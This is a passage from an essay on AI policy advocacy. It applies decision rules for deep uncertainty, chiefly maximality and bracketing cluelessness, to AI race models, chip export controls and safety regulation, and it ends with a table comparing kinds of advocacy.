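Finding out more before acting can also qualify. Suppose a study could reveal how Beijing would react to the chip controls, and Washington would then adopt them only if the reaction would be mild. If the chance of a mild reaction is 30%, the study lowers the expected risk by 2.1 points compared with not adopting the controls. If the chance is 60%, it lowers the risk by 2.4 points compared with adopting them without the study. The benefit is at least 2.1 points at every probability in between, so the advocate doesn't need a best guess of the probability. A real study would be less reliable,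 and Washington might ignore it, but both problems shrink the benefit without reversing it.

DiGiovanni doubts that work meant to help people make better decisions later escapes the problem of unawareness. He argues that such work also has large unintended effects, including on events that could determine the course of the future.

Agreement between race models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models are closely related. Many keep Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions that a disaster harms everyone and that a team loses a fixed amount if a rival wins safely. Most leave out war, and few include what a winning government might do to its own citizens. A policy can look good in all of them because they share a gap. Agreement is more convincing when the models have different structures, as when a common limit helps in both Armstrong and colleagues' single contest and Gan's simulation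 of a race over many months.

### Does bracketing let an advocate ignore the race?

Suppose the chip controls also keep powerful chips away from criminal groups, which lowers the risk of disaster by one point however Beijing reacts. Adding this to the race effect gives a total between 1.1 points worse and 2.9 points better, so we still don't know whether the controls help or harm overall. An advocate may find this too cautious and ask why, if nobody knows whether the race effect is good or bad, we shouldn't set it aside and act on the clear benefit.

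*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decision rule that seems to allow this. Its main example compares donating to a charity that provides malaria nets with donating to one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future people get 50 if the world's resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the money goes to wishes, but could be far higher or somewhat lower if it goes to nets, because saving lives changes the size of the population.

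If that chance is between 20% and 80%, the nets are worth anything from −60 to 30 in total, compared with 6 for the wish, so the total gives no answer. Bracketing sets future people aside, because nobody can say which donation is better for them. That leaves 10 against 1, and the nets win. (The paper's own range starts at 30%, which would make the nets never better for future people and often worse. The example therefore needs a lower starting point.)

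Kollin and colleagues describe two versions. Bottom-up bracketing drops each individual for whom the better option is unclear and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing finds the largest groups for which the better option is clear, and favors an option if it leaves at least one of those groups better off and none worse off. They prefer the top-down version because bottom-up bracketing can reject a policy that is certain to do more good. For example, an agreement might be certain to save 20 lives in either America or China and cause 10 deaths in the other, and nobody can say how likely each country is to be the one that gains. Bottom-up bracketing drops both countries because the effect on each is unclear, even though the agreement is certain to save 10 lives on net across the two. It then rejects the agreement if someone in a third country is certain to suffer even a small harm.

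Both versions set aside people, or regions of space and time, but not causal channels. Each person has a single value for each outcome, which includes everything that happens to them by any route. A reply beneath Clifton's informal post, also called *Bracketing Cluelessness*, likewise points out that the rule does not require people to look only at the first-order consequences of an action.

This decides the chip case, because a disaster caused by a reckless race would kill the same people as one caused by criminals with powerful chips. If everyone faces both dangers equally, the controls could change each person's risk by anything from an increase of 1.1 points to a decrease of 2.9 points. The better option is therefore unclear for any individual or group, so bracketing leaves nobody to base the decision on. Bracketing thus gives the same answer as the maximality rule and does not allow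 the advocate to count the one point alone.

The answer can change if the benefits and the race effect fall in different places or times. Suppose the controls prevent cyberattacks next year, and no race could end in disaster before 2030. An advocate who evaluates each region of space and time separately can set aside the years after 2030 and count next year's benefit, as long as they also count next year's costs. But the advocate would then support the controls because they prevent cyberattacks, and could not claim that the controls make the race safer.

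Regions of space and time are an awkward choice, however. Clifton thinks that bracketing by region gives more useful answers than bracketing by person, but that regions don't seem to matter morally. Persons do matter, but almost any large policy changes who is born later. DiGiovanni notes a similar problem with using moments of people's lives. Some future moments exist only if an action backfires and others only if it succeeds, so the action will be clearly bad for one large group of moments and clearly good for another. When such groups conflict, we can't use bracketing to decide whether to take the action.

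Kollin and colleagues use their theory to argue for helping people in the near term, since people are usually most clueless about the far future. Focusing on the near term doesn't remove race effects either. As a commenter on Clifton's post pointed out, AI might soon kill the people who receive malaria nets. The reply was that an advocate still has to show that some particular action reduces that danger, and the race models leave that in doubt.

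### Why channels are hard to bracket

Kollin and colleagues suggest that one could extend bracketing from people to reasons for acting. An advocate might then treat the race effect as one reason and set it aside. A commenter on Clifton's post says this kind of extension isn't properly worked out, and the chip example shows one of the difficulties. The table splits the race effect into the part due to the wider gap and the part due to extra enmity, applying the change in the gap first.

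| What the advocate counts | If a mild reaction is 30% likely | If a mild reaction is 60% likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider gap | 6.5 points better | 8.0 points better |
| Extra enmity | 8.6 points worse | 6.1 points worse |
| Whole race effect | 2.1 points worse | 1.9 points better |
| Fewer chips for criminals | 1.0 point better | 1.0 point better |
| Everything | 1.1 points worse | 2.9 points better |

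If the advocate counts the race effect as one reason, its sign is unclear, so the advocate drops it and supports the controls. If the wider gap and the extra enmity count as separate reasons, each has a clear sign. The wider gap and the benefit of keeping chips from criminals together favour the controls, while the extra enmity and that same benefit together count against them. Adding the remaining reason to either combination would make its overall sign unclear, so the two combinations conflict and the rule doesn't settle whether to support the controls. The answer therefore depends on how the advocate divides up the effects, and the race models don't establish which division is right.

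Even when bracketing yields a result, DiGiovanni doubts that it should count as much as an ordinary finding that one action has better expected consequences. An advocate who sets the race effect aside has not shown that it is small.

### Are good policies clearly worth it?

Some advocates think this reasoning gives far too much weight to the risk of backfiring. The rules they have in mind would make a developer get a second opinion, for instance from an auditor or insurer, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. They estimate that a strict American regime would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion a year. If a life is worth $1 million, even a 0.1% chance of saving a billion lives is worth $1 trillion.

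These advocates don't believe companies would leave the United States to avoid such rules. They also see little point in waiting for more certainty, because AI is changing faster each year and rules will only get harder to design. They say anyone who still doubts that regulation would help should name a specific harm large enough to outweigh the benefits.

Sceptics can name several ways a rule could do harm, including by shrinking the lead over a reckless rival or provoking a more hostile reaction from Beijing. They can also point out that the trillion-dollar figure assumes the rule lowers the risk. If a rule raised the chance of the same catastrophe by 0.1%, the same arithmetic would give a trillion-dollar loss. High stakes make it more important to know whether a policy helps or harms, but they are not evidence for either.

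The advocates have a stronger case for rules that barely reduce the leader's gap. At the starting point of the chip example, a rule that reduced the gap by 0.001 would raise the risk by about 0.17 points through its effect on the race. An audit with that effect would be worth having if it prevented more risk than it added. The fee for an audit is tiny next to the cost of training a large model, so the main concern is how long the audit delays a release, if at all. A rule that delayed the leader by months would need much better evidence, as would any policy intended mainly to weaken a rival.

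Advocacy can also backfire in ways that race models don't include. Some people who work on AI policy believe that persuading President Biden to issue an executive order on AI turned Republicans against regulation they had no strong views about before. Others think the opposition is shallow and that advocates can avoid the problem by finding supporters in both parties.

People who compare advocacy with doing nothing may also be using the wrong comparison, since most of them would otherwise do something else. A commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by the AI researcher, agreed that public advocacy has risks but said much the same argument works against technical safety research. That research could progress too slowly to prevent a disaster, or speed up the race by drawing more talented people into AI.

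### Comparing kinds of advocacy

The table ranks eight kinds of advocacy by how much the choice of model affects whether they raise or lower disaster risk. The ranking is a judgement based on the models covered so far, and it assumes that the advocacy achieves its aims.

| Kind of advocacy | Usual effect on risk | How far the sign depends on the model | What could reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
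| Correcting exaggerated estimates of a rival | Lowers it | Little | No model here reverses it, but if the estimate was right after all, the rival wins more often |
| Strategic-stakes rhetoric | Raises it | Little | Listeners also come to see a disaster as much worse |
| Reassurance that lowers enmity | Lowers it | Little | A milder defeat makes it more tempting to break an agreement not to race |
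| International limits on every racer | Lowers it | Somewhat | Rivals distrust each other and detect cheating too slowly |
| Warnings of disaster | Lowers it | Somewhat | Listeners hear only that AI is powerful, or fear only their rival's AI |
| Transparency about capabilities | Either | Heavily | How close the rivals are, how much luck matters and how fast each can respond |
| Safety rules in one country | Lowers it if there is no foreign rival, otherwise either | Heavily | Whether the first country to finish ends the danger, and when the rules slow the leader |
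| Chip export controls | Either | Heavily | Whether the laggard could cause a disaster, and how much the gap and enmity change |

Advocacy that reduces risk across different assumptions may still not be the most valuable kind, because it may not succeed. Officials may ignore a correction, and a government may agree to international limits only after years of work by thousands of people. Chip controls are more likely to pass soon, and in the worked example they change the risk by six or seven points. Good evidence about how Beijing would react could therefore make them a better use of an advocate's time than work that is less likely to backfire but has little chance of success. Without that evidence, an advocate who supports the controls to make the race safer is guessing how China will react.
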